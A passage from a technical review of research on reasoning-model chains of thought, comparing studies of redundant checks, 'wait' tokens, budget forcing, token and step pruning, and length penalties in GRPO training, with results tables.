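Repeated checks may be more useful as training data. Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets from them, cutting the traces after the first answer in one set, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two small models on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the six-answer set covered only half as many questions as the one-answer set. Models trained on the six-answer set were still 4.05 points more accurate on average, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that the longer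 traces show the model several routes to the same result.

#### The earliest point at which the model could answer

Zhai and colleagues cut traces from the end and found much more redundancy, because they also counted steps before the first written answer. If a correct trace has N steps and the model could already answer after the first k*, its redundancy is 1 − k*/N. A ten-step trace that could have stopped after four steps is therefore 60% redundant. They used 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, which gave 1,880 correct traces. As a check, they had GPT-4o mini answer from the same opening steps.

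| Model | GSM8K, model itself | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | MATH-500, model itself | MATH-500, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median k* was a single step. The models could probably have answered many of these problems with no trace at all, but k* can't be lower than one, so it doesn't distinguish those problems from ones that needed the first step. Answering without the trace could also explain why GPT-4o mini needed more of Qwen3's traces than Qwen3 did, although Zhai and colleagues attribute that to Qwen3's familiarity with its own style. Because k* records the earliest success, it also counts lucky guesses, and a long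 trace offers dozens of chances to guess. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, redundancy fell to between 46% and 85%, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed 32 steps on average, compared with 4.5 on the easiest.

Zhai and colleagues attribute this redundancy to rewards that depend only on correctness. In their mathematical model, such rewards never make it optimal to stop, but this holds only if the reasoner can't detect when it has finished the problem. Each problem requires K successful steps, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the reasoner can also write idle text or stop. A reasoner that could detect the Kth success could stop there, after K/p attempts on average, and always be right.

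Reinforcement learning can shorten traces even when the reward ignores length. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to begin sentences with "Wait", then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The word disappeared, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. A token limit probably caused part of the shortening, because unfinished responses received no reward, but "Wait" also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit.

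### Reconsidering unprompted and on cue

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of a trace. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords or sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o label more than a million traces from different stages of training. Only 6.3% contained a change of strategy.

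Across all three tasks, the smallest model was right in 2.6% of traces where it changed strategy and 16.4% of those where it didn't. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the model changed strategy most often on the puzzles, which it almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between problems and for sampling temperature, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. Even that gap doesn't show that changing strategy did harm, since the model may have switched because the attempt was already going badly. But unprompted changes didn't reliably help, even when the model was uncertain.

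Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. When the researchers queried it again on every problem with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", its mathematics accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that was 70% accurate and changed its answers at the same rates would get worse, though a stronger model might be better at keeping its right answers.

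On crosswords, corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out, so the net gain was 0.45 points. The second attempt was a new query, so the result doesn't show what the same words would do in the middle of a trace. A second query with neutral wording would have shown whether the cue mattered or the model only needed another attempt.

### Forcing the model to continue

Budget forcing does intervene in the trace itself. When the model tries to finish reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds "Wait", so the model has to continue. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces. Forcing raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, which is two more problems out of 30. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) cites this gain as evidence that a model can present a finished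 answer before its reasoning is finished.

Later tests found smaller or less consistent gains. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the published outputs of s1 and found that its accuracy fluctuated after more than four "Waits", because it kept switching between answers to the same problem. Wu also added "Wait" to the finished responses of four other models:

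| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy after no, one and two "Waits" | Answer unchanged after the second "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3%, 30.0%, 30.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3%, 14.4%, 15.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6%, 16.7%, 18.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 32B | 77.8%, 77.8%, 77.8% | 97.8% |

The largest gain was about one extra problem out of 30. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time, so the second "Wait" usually didn't lead to a new check.

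Training also affects the result. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), one version of a 7-billion-parameter model did better than two alternatives when forced to continue two to six times, but its accuracy dipped at eight. One of the alternatives got worse throughout. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested forced continuation on a model trained with a fixed token budget. It added about 2,600 tokens per answer, but accuracy had already levelled off. Qian and colleagues had more success making an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation continue with words such as "So" and "Hmm". Its accuracy on GSM8K kept rising after the unforced model's had levelled off, but on AIME it was more accurate than the unforced model only beyond 6,144 tokens.

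Forcing a model to keep reasoning seems more promising when something has made it stop too early. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that placing a long text in the prompt made models reason less about the problem. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of those shortened traces improved the accuracy of both models tested. It helped more when the researchers also removed the long text.

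### Penalising marker words

If most checks only confirm the answer, making "wait" less likely might save tokens with little loss of accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned a list of words that included "wait", "but", "check", "again" and "now". On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B used 31% fewer tokens, and its accuracy went from 66.7% to 68.0%. Qwen3-32B used 14% fewer, and its accuracy went from 66.7% to 64.4%. Both changes in accuracy are small enough to be chance. Accuracy fell more for Kimi-VL, a smaller model that reasons about images, which lost 7 points on its hardest test while using 60% fewer tokens.

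Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) used a milder penalty in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. They studied quantised models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory. Reducing a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation to 3 bits per weight lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its traces from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 52% of its failures, the 3-bit model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 26% at full precision. Some of these right answers may have been luck, since a model that tries many answers will sometimes land on the correct one.

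The researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of 50 marker words at every step. The table shows averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, before and after the penalty.

| Model | Full precision, accuracy | Full precision, tokens | 3-bit, accuracy | 3-bit, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 1.5B | 48.5% → 50.7% | 11,200 → 10,100 | 29.0% → 35.2% | 28,000 → 21,600 |
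| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 7B | 63.5% → 66.7% | 9,000 → 8,100 | 57.3% → 57.5% | 11,000 → 9,900 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 61.3% → 62.1% | 9,600 → 9,100 | 46.8% → 47.6% | 10,100 → 9,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 14B | 70.7% → 74.1% | 8,500 → 7,600 | 66.7% → 67.4% | 9,700 → 9,200 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% → 80.7% | 9,900 → 9,000 | 72.9% → 73.7% | 10,500 → 9,500 |

The accuracy gains are probably overstated, because Lotfi and colleagues report them at the penalty strength that worked best for each model and precision. Their results for the smallest model don't have this problem. Averaged over six quantised versions, its traces were 12% to 23% shorter at every strength tested, with the same or slightly higher accuracy.

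The penalty also changed which mistakes the model made. With it, the 3-bit version of the smallest model abandoned a right answer on 58 MATH-500 problems, down from 139. Other errors rose from 126 to 136, so the penalty may have prevented a few useful corrections.

Qian and colleagues found that banning the words at their information peaks clearly reduced accuracy, while banning an equal number of random tokens did not. This seems to conflict with the results above, but their list included words like "So" and "Therefore", which lead towards a conclusion, and Lotfi and colleagues deliberately left "so" off theirs. Random tokens are also a weak control, because a model rarely needs any particular one of them. When Lotfi and colleagues penalised 50 common mathematical and formatting tokens instead, accuracy fell by up to 9.5 points and traces grew by up to 41%.

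### Why the word and the check can come apart

Suppose the model in the pencil problem miscalculates 48 − 18 as 20 and puts 4 pencils in each bag. With "wait" banned, it can still write "5 × 4 + 18 = 38, which doesn't match 48" and correct itself. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B worked through the same algebra five times on one problem. When they banned the marker words, it still rejected a false solution and tested the remaining one in both equations. Stopping a trace after its first answer would have prevented any later check, whatever its wording.

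The strength of the penalty also matters. Subtracting 1 from the score of "wait" lowers a 50% probability to 27%, but a 99% probability only to 97%. A mild penalty therefore removes many of the "waits" that were about as likely as not, and keeps most of those that were nearly certain. This may be why a mild penalty worked well in quantised models, since Lotfi and colleagues found that quantisation changes a model's predictions most where they are already uncertain.

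A complete ban removes both kinds of "wait", and some models seem to depend on the word to start a check. Wang and colleagues found that three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason from larger models' outputs, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025 under the ban. Those models may have learned to check their work mainly from examples where a marker word introduced the check. Lotfi and colleagues' DeepSeek distillations also learned from a larger model's traces, but they kept their accuracy under the milder penalty, which still let them write "wait" when they strongly favoured it.

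## Which tokens can be deleted from a finished chain of thought?

Banning "wait" changes a trace while the model is writing it, but many researchers instead delete part of a finished trace and check whether the model still gives the right answer. If it does, they tend to call the deleted text redundant, which can mean three different things. The answer may still be readable from the remaining text, a second model (the student) may be able to learn from the shortened chain, or the original model may have been able to write the later steps without the deleted text. Few deletion experiments test whether the original model could have done so, although a developer needs to know this before penalising any kind of text.

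Suppose a model has to find the remainder of 7¹⁰³ after division by 5, and writes:

- 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so I can use powers of 2.
- Their remainders are 2, 4, 3, 1, and then the cycle repeats.
- 103 = 4 × 25 + 3.
- The answer is the third remainder in the cycle, which is 3.

As in the pencil problem, we can still read the answer if we delete everything except the last line, but without the line about the cycle, the model would have had no reason to divide 103 by 4. A student model trained on many such chains with that line missing might learn to find the cycle internally, or it might learn to divide by 4 every time, which works for remainders after division by 5 but not by 7.

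Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, try to measure more than readability. Their *sufficiency* score is the share of five attempts in which the model gives the right answer from the kept steps. Their *attainability* score measures how natural those steps look after the question:

attainability = 1 − (P(kept steps) − P(full chain)) / (P(bare answer) − P(full chain)),

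where P is perplexity, which is higher for text that the model finds more surprising. The score is 1 if the kept steps are as predictable as the full chain, and 0 if they are as surprising as stating the answer straight after the question.

The researchers first removed steps that gave away the answer on their own, along with everything after the point where the model could already answer. They then kept deleting steps as long as both scores stayed at 0.8 or above. In five reasoning models, 18% to 31% of the steps in this opening part remained on average. Deleting in random order left 22% to 33%, so many different small selections of steps pass the test. A step's absence from one selection therefore doesn't show that it did nothing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the deletion order from the text, 31% to 43% remained.

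Attainability is a closer test of whether the model could have written the shortened chain, but it isn't conclusive. Perplexity averages over tokens, so a chain can have low perplexity despite an unexplained jump if most of its words are predictable. The model also never has to write the kept steps itself.

### Greedy pruning

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, delete one token at a time. In each round, they try removing each remaining token and compute a likelihood under the model. They then delete the token whose removal leaves that likelihood highest, and repeat until the chain is short enough. One version scores only the answer, log P(answer | question, kept tokens). The main version also scores the kept tokens, log P(kept tokens, answer | question), so it favors keeping text to which the model assigns high probability.

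To see which kinds of tokens survived, the researchers had GPT-5 mini sort the tokens of 1,000 GSM8K solutions into six categories. Pronouns and other references to earlier items were deleted first, and verbal descriptions of arithmetic, such as "half" or "remaining", were also deleted early. Grammatical words, names and phrases like "now we need to" were deleted at about the average rate, while numbers, operators and equations lasted longest. A repeated "30" counts as a number, like the first, so these categories don't show whether restated results survived.

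Part of this order may come from the scoring method. In the main version, every token that stays adds its own surprisal to the total, so predictable tokens add little, and digits in a calculation are often predictable. When the researchers scored only the answer, numbers still lasted longest, but the differences between token types shrank. The ranking also changed as the chain got shorter. Scores from the full chain predicted late deletions less well than scores recomputed along the way, so a token's importance depends on which other tokens remain.

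Singh and Hakkani-Tür then trained two weaker models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on the pruned chains. Models trained on greedily pruned chains did better than models trained on chains cut to the same length by four other deletion methods. The models also did better when more of the chain was kept, so even the best method removed something useful for learning. Llama 2 learned less from chains pruned to preserve only the answer's likelihood, which suggests that preserving this likelihood isn't enough to make a chain good training data.

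A student model trained on chains with 30% of their tokens removed wrote 134 tokens per solution, compared with 189 for one trained on full chains. It could therefore write later steps without most of the deleted words, but only after training to do so. The chains were short, averaging about 250 tokens on GSM8K, and all were correct. The method needs roughly n² forward passes for a chain of n tokens, so it is impractical for chains of many thousands of tokens.

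#### The choice of tokens matters more than the number

*TokenSkip* (2025) uses a method that needs less computation. It ranks tokens by importance, deletes those below a cut-off and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The importance scores come from a separate model, without information about how the reasoning model uses the tokens. Zhao and colleagues combined their necessity and sufficiency scores into one ranking and compared it with TokenSkip and other methods. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, averaged across pruning levels and compared with training on full chains.

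| How the method ranks tokens | Change in accuracy | Reduction in output |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity and sufficiency combined | −2.4% | 21.3% |
| TokenSkip | −4.3% | 20.0% |
| How surprising each token is | −29.2% | 17.6% |
| Attention traced back through the layers | −35.1% | 21.4% |
| Attention received from later tokens (H2O) | −45.2% | 22.0% |

All five methods shortened the output by about a fifth, but the loss of accuracy ranged from almost none to nearly half. On MATH-500, the combined ranking slightly raised accuracy in both models tested.

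A student trained on shortened chains can also fail because they lack tokens that a reader of the finished chain would not need. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) reports that most responses from models trained with TokenSkip ran to the maximum length, and suggests that the method had removed tokens the models needed to end their reasoning. A test on a finished chain can't detect this failure, because the experimenter ends the reasoning for the model.

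### Why numbers survive

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) helps clarify what numbers contribute. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was when it chose a token, and earlier papers disagreed about whether to delete low-entropy or high-entropy tokens. The researchers kept different kinds of token from the traces of six reasoning models and asked the models for an answer. They also repeated the test, giving each kept token the hidden states it had in the full trace.

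The table shows how much of the trace the models needed, on average, to keep 90% of their original accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Tokens kept first | Text only | Text with original hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | All of it | 9% |
| Low entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Low entropy, excluding numbers | All of it | 70% |
| High entropy | 93% | 78% |

Low-entropy tokens did well mainly because many of them were digits, but digits alone were nearly useless as text. In one example, the correct answer was 27, but the model answered 729 when given only numbers from the trace, a tenth of its length, even though "27" appeared among them several times.

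The same digits were almost enough when they kept their original hidden states. This doesn't show whether the surrounding words were needed. The hidden states had taken in information from those words before the researchers deleted the words, but a number late in the trace may also carry the final answer in its hidden state. Line breaks and sentence endings did badly even with their original states, and on graduate-level science questions no kind of token did better than a random selection.

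### Deleting whole steps

Deleting individual words can leave text the model can't follow, so Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, delete whole steps. They average the entropy of the tokens in each step, replace the steps with the lowest average with a skip marker, and have the model write only the final answer. On 50 problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation kept its accuracy until they had removed 80% of the steps. Accuracy began to fall at 40% when they removed random steps, and immediately when they removed high-entropy steps.

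This comparison overstates the method's advantage because low-entropy steps are short. Removing 80% of them removed only about 40% of the tokens, and removing 40% of the steps at random probably removed about the same share. The two methods may therefore have started to fail at the same percentage of tokens removed. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* matched the amount of text and found that selecting sentences for low or high entropy did not reliably beat selecting them at random. With gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, random selection preserved 78% to 90% of the original accuracy at moderate to high rates of deletion, compared with 40% to 79% for low-entropy selection.

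Random deletion may work this well because long traces repeat their answers. If five sentences state the answer, a random fifth of the trace will include at least one of them about 67% of the time. Unlike Nikankin and colleagues, the researchers did not first remove sentences that stated the answer.

#### Predictable steps can still do work

Li and colleagues support their method with a proof that

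I(step; answer | all other steps) ≤ H(step | earlier steps).

The left side of the bound is the information a step adds about the answer once all the other steps are known, and the right side is the step's entropy. The other steps include the later ones, so the bound applies to reading a finished chain. It doesn't establish whether the model could have written the later steps without this one.

A low-entropy step can also save a lot of work. A model may write the 30 in 48 − 18 = 30 with almost no entropy and still need it for the next step. If a model always writes the same chain for a given question, every step has zero entropy, so the bound implies that the whole chain adds no information. This is true even on the cup problem, where He and colleagues showed that erasing the chain reduces accuracy to chance.

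Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on its pruned chains, which makes it possible to compare reading with learning.

| Benchmark | Full chain | Same model reading a pruned chain | After training on pruned chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH-500 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 85.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 30.0% |

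On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the model could still read the answers from pruned chains, but it did worse after it was trained to write such chains. The differences are small, and the pruning may not be the only cause, because the researchers left out training examples longer than 4,096 tokens, while the model normally wrote about 16,000 to 18,000 tokens on AIME.

### Removing checks and removing derivations

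*Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) chose what to delete by its role in the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each training chain into logical steps and connecting phrases, then linked each step to the ones it depended on. The researchers removed derivation steps, such as intermediate calculations, from one set of chains and checks from another. They then fine-tuned two DeepSeek-R1 distillations on the pruned chains. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, with the change in output length in brackets.

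| Removed from the training chains | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7% | 57.0% |
| All checks | 62.9% (−6%) | 63.0% (−10%) |
| All derivation steps | 38.1% (−63%) | 41.5% (−82%) |
| Only the connecting phrases in checks | 31.8% (−4%) | 30.4% (−1%) |

Removing derivations lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 25% to 5% on AIME, but only from 80% to 73% on GSM8K, where a model can do more of the computation internally. We would expect this pattern if models need to write out the derivations.

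The benefit of removing checks is less certain. About half of the average gain came from the AMC, a school competition with only 40 problems in the test. Removing only some of the checks did not help the Llama model, which then scored between 53.6% and 57.1%. Both models had already learned to check their work, and their outputs barely got shorter, so they may have kept checking. The result therefore suggests that checks were poor material for further training, not that the models could solve problems without them. In contrast, Kang and colleagues found that training models on traces with more repeated answers improved the models' first answers.

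The large drop in accuracy reported for connecting phrases is probably an artefact. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 65% to 2.5% on the AMC, but it stayed at 81% on MATH-500 and rose slightly on AIME, which is harder than the AMC. A loss of reasoning ability is unlikely to produce that pattern, but a change in how the model formatted its answers might. These numbers also don't support the researchers' conclusion that connecting phrases have little effect on the model's predictions.

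### Merging steps from several attempts

In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) build short chains from several attempts at the same problem. They sample 16 solutions to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems and compare the steps. They merge two steps if the steps have similar meanings and swapping one for the other doesn't make the model less certain about the rest of the chain. They can then join the beginning of one solution to a shorter ending from another.

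For each problem, the preferred path is a correct one that is short in both tokens and steps. The other path in the pair is either a correct one with at least five more steps and 1.5 times as many tokens, or a longer incorrect one. Training makes the preferred path more likely relative to the other. A second term in the training objective raises the probability of the preferred path itself, because otherwise both probabilities can fall together.

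The trained models used 28.1% fewer tokens and 26.8% fewer steps across two DeepSeek-R1 distillations and benchmarks in mathematics and programming, with no overall loss of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.8% to 58.3%. Pan and colleagues measured length only for correct answers, which could distort the reduction, but the reduction on MATH-500 was similar when they included every response.

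These models wrote the shorter chains themselves, so this is better evidence than a test in which a model only reads an answer from edited text. But it doesn't identify which steps the original model could have skipped. Merging also accounts for only a small part of the saving. Training with the same objective but preferring the shortest correct sample reduced the average length on MATH-500 from 3,709 tokens to 2,373, with 92.8% accuracy. ChainPrune reduced it to 2,170, with 93.0% accuracy.

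### Deleting while the model is still writing

In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) remove tokens from the KV cache during generation, so the model has to write its later steps without them. Every 100 to 200 tokens, the software inserts a message telling the model to stop and summarise, followed by the marker that ends its reasoning. It measures how much attention this marker gives to each earlier token. It then divides the trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and removes tokens from the sections that received the least attention, starting with the tokens that received the least. It then deletes the inserted message, and the model continues.

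For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 57.9% to 63.4%, although the average cache was only 3% smaller. Most of the gain came from three small sets, AMC and the two AIME sets. Removing random tokens left accuracy on AIME 2024 at 36.7% but raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 23.3% to 33.3%, close to the full method's 36.7%.

The length limit may also explain the rise in accuracy. Choi and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, whereas Pan and colleagues allowed the same model 32,768, and it scored 54.8% on AIME 2024. Many of the model's traces were probably unfinished under Choi and colleagues' limit, so anything that made it finish sooner would have raised its score. Heavier deletion reduced accuracy. A smaller model scored 42.6% on MATH-500 with a cache of the usual size, 40.2% with half that size, and 36.0%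 with a quarter.

Even this method doesn't show that the model could have skipped writing the text. Singh and Hakkani-Tür point out that information from a removed token can survive in the cached states of later tokens, so the test shows only whether the model still has to attend to the removed token directly.

The evidence is more direct for text at the end of a trace. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that the model's preferred answer often becomes stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. They trained probes to detect this point from the hidden states and stopped the model there, which shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. If the model can already give its answer at that point, it could have skipped the rest, because no later reasoning has to build on it.

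## What do length penalties in training remove?

Most deletion experiments edit a trace that a model has already written. A length penalty changes the model, which then has to produce the shorter trace step by step, without a longer draft to cut from.

### One group of answers

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question and training compares their scores. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang et al., 2026) starts from the simplest reward with a length penalty. A correct answer of L tokens scores 1 − γL, where γ is the penalty per token, and a wrong answer scores 0. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of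 the scores, which doesn't change their signs.

Suppose a model answers the pencil problem four times and γ is 0.001. The average score is then 0.6.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: only the three equations, correct | 50 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| B: restates the question, then the three equations, correct | 100 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| C: miscalculates 48 − 18, finds the mistake in a check, correct | 450 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
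| D: divides 48 by 5, wrong | 40 | 0 | −0.60 |

Answer C is right, but training discourages it. All 450 of its tokens get the same −0.05, including the equations and the check that corrected the answer. The restated question in B gets +0.30, although A didn't need it. These numbers don't identify which tokens were superfluous. Over many groups, training does treat some kinds of token differently, because equations appear in both short and long answers while checks appear mostly in long ones. But this only separates out what long answers tend to contain, which may include whatever made them correct.

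A negative advantage for C may be justified. D's advantage is much more negative, and if the model can reliably solve the problem in the style of A, making C rarer does no harm. The danger is that A succeeded partly by luck, or that the model also stops checking its work on problems where it makes more mistakes.

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes this sign change in the training of a small language model. Correct answers scored 1 if they were no longer than the median and 0.5 if they were longer, while wrong answers scored 0. If a share p of the answers is correct and half of those are long, the average score is 0.75p. Once p passes two thirds, this average exceeds the 0.5 that a long correct answer earns, so training discourages long correct answers. Vollmer fixed this with a one-line clamp.

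Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) use a similar rule in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*. They raise the advantage of every correct answer to at least the smallest positive value in the group, and cap the advantage of wrong answers at zero. They also give less weight to text after the first correct answer. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.1% accuracy with 4,656 tokens, compared with 71.3% and 7,263 tokens after ordinary GRPO. But on the two AIME sets, their model was 2.3 and 2.8 points less accurate than the GRPO model.

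*HMPO* (2026) uses a reward that scores a correct answer zero if it exceeds the token budget, the same as a wrong answer.

### Two faults in the plain penalty

Peng and colleagues write the advantage of a correct answer, before the division by the standard deviation, as

A = (1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G) × L̄),

where n of the G answers are correct and L̄ is the average length of the correct ones. The first fault they identify is a *diluted length baseline*. A fair comparison would set L against L̄, but the formula sets it against a fraction of L̄, because wrong answers contribute no length to the average. In the pencil group, L̄ is 200 and n/G is 0.75, so the formula compares C's 450 tokens with 150. Against the full 200, C's advantage would be zero instead of −0.05.

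The formula can also be rearranged as

A = (1 − n/G)(1 − γL̄) − γ(L − L̄).

This shows that dilution reduces the credit for being correct but doesn't change how training ranks two correct answers, since the second term already compares each answer's length with L̄. If γ is 0.00005 and correct answers average 12,000 tokens, the credit falls by 60%. The loss matters most on hard problems, where correct answers are long and rare.

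The second fault is that a fixed γ penalizes each token equally on competition problems and grade-school ones, although a competition problem may need many more tokens.

The remedy, which Peng and colleagues call DDCA, separates the two goals:

A = A_acc − β × A_len.

A_acc compares an answer's correctness with the average of the other answers. A_len applies only to correct answers. It measures how many standard deviations an answer's length is from L̄, maps this to a value r between 0 and 1, and subtracts the average r of the other correct answers. It then multiplies the result by n/G, so the penalty shrinks when few answers are correct. With β = 0.2, answer C's advantage becomes about +0.26, while those of A and B remain slightly higher at +0.38 and +0.36. If all four answers were correct, A_acc would be zero, but the longest answer would still get a negative advantage.

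The table gives accuracy and average length for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 tokens | 85.0%, 4,662 | 21.9%, 12,158 |
| Reinforcement learning, no length penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 86.1%, 4,166 | 25.0%, 11,202 |
| GRPO with plain penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 84.3%, 3,069 | 23.3%, 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 86.2%, 3,248 | 26.5%, 9,616 |

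Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too strong on hard problems and too weak on easy ones, but their results support only the claim about hard problems. The plain penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where it removed three quarters of the text. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation may explain this. If four correct answers have 50, 60, 70 and 80 tokens, their scores are almost identical, but after the division their advantages range from +1.3 to −1.3. A difference of 30 tokens then counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. DDCA also rescales lengths, but β keeps their effect small.

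Removing the difficulty factor from DDCA lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%. Restoring the diluted baseline lowered it only to 25.4% and made the answers longer. The mismatch that the difficulty factor corrects therefore seems to be a more serious fault than the diluted baseline, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. On a second model, which had already received more reinforcement learning, DDCA cut the average length by 32%, while accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2%.

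*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a similar correction, in which the length penalty on correct answers shrinks as the share of correct answers falls. But *To Think or Not to Think* found that allocating tokens by measured accuracy may not put them where a change in length affects accuracy. If a question is far beyond the model's ability, a lenient penalty just allows more failed reasoning.

### When the model stops reasoning

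Some penalties also penalize wrong answers for their length. If every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one gets a positive advantage, so training rewards the model for stopping early. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) varied the size of this penalty and found that larger penalties generally made answers shrink faster towards collapse, in which traces become very short and accuracy stays well below its peak. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers prevented the main failure but didn't guarantee stability. Of two runs that differed only in their random seed, one kept 84.4% accuracy with 59% fewer tokens, while the other degenerated.

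*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gradual version of this in a model that predicts search queries. When the length penalty applied regardless of output quality, the share of outputs with explicit reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%. Quality first rose to 72.8%, then fell to 64.8%. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have concluded that the reasoning was redundant. The report also warns against rewarding an exact target length, because a model can reach it by repeating itself.

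In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), two settings of an explicit length penalty drove accuracy to zero. Training stayed stable when several problems instead shared a fixed token budget, with no penalty for tokens used within it. The explicit penalties may have been too strong, since the other studies here trained with penalties without losing all accuracy.

### Charging steps by their importance

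*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAP, a method meant to direct the penalty at the text that contributes least. SWAP divides each trace into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step k, it measures ℓₖ, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer. A step's gain is gₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁.

The target length is the median length of the correct answers in the group. A trace of length L above the target gets a total charge of

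P = λ(L − target) / target,

which SWAP divides among the steps in proportion to exp(−gₖ/τ). Steps with small or negative gains pay most, and τ sets how uneven the division is. Each step also earns a reward Δₖ if it takes the log-probability above its previous highest value, so its total reward is Δₖ − P × wₖ, where wₖ is its share of the charge. These rewards affect only correct answers.

The researchers compared several versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation. The last two columns are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

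| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% | 26.7% | 23.5% | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Penalty on the whole trace | 79.5% | 29.8% | 21.8% | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Progress rewards, no length penalty | 85.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Fixed charge for every step | 83.7% | 25.2% | 20.6% | 49.1% | 2,250 |
| Total charge divided evenly | 86.4% | 32.9% | 25.4% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
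| SWAP | 86.5% | 33.9% | 23.3% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

The whole-trace penalty shortened the traces by 56% and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9 points. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the removal of essential steps, but average accuracy rose slightly. That version also lacked the rewards for progress, which may explain part of the gap between it and SWAP.

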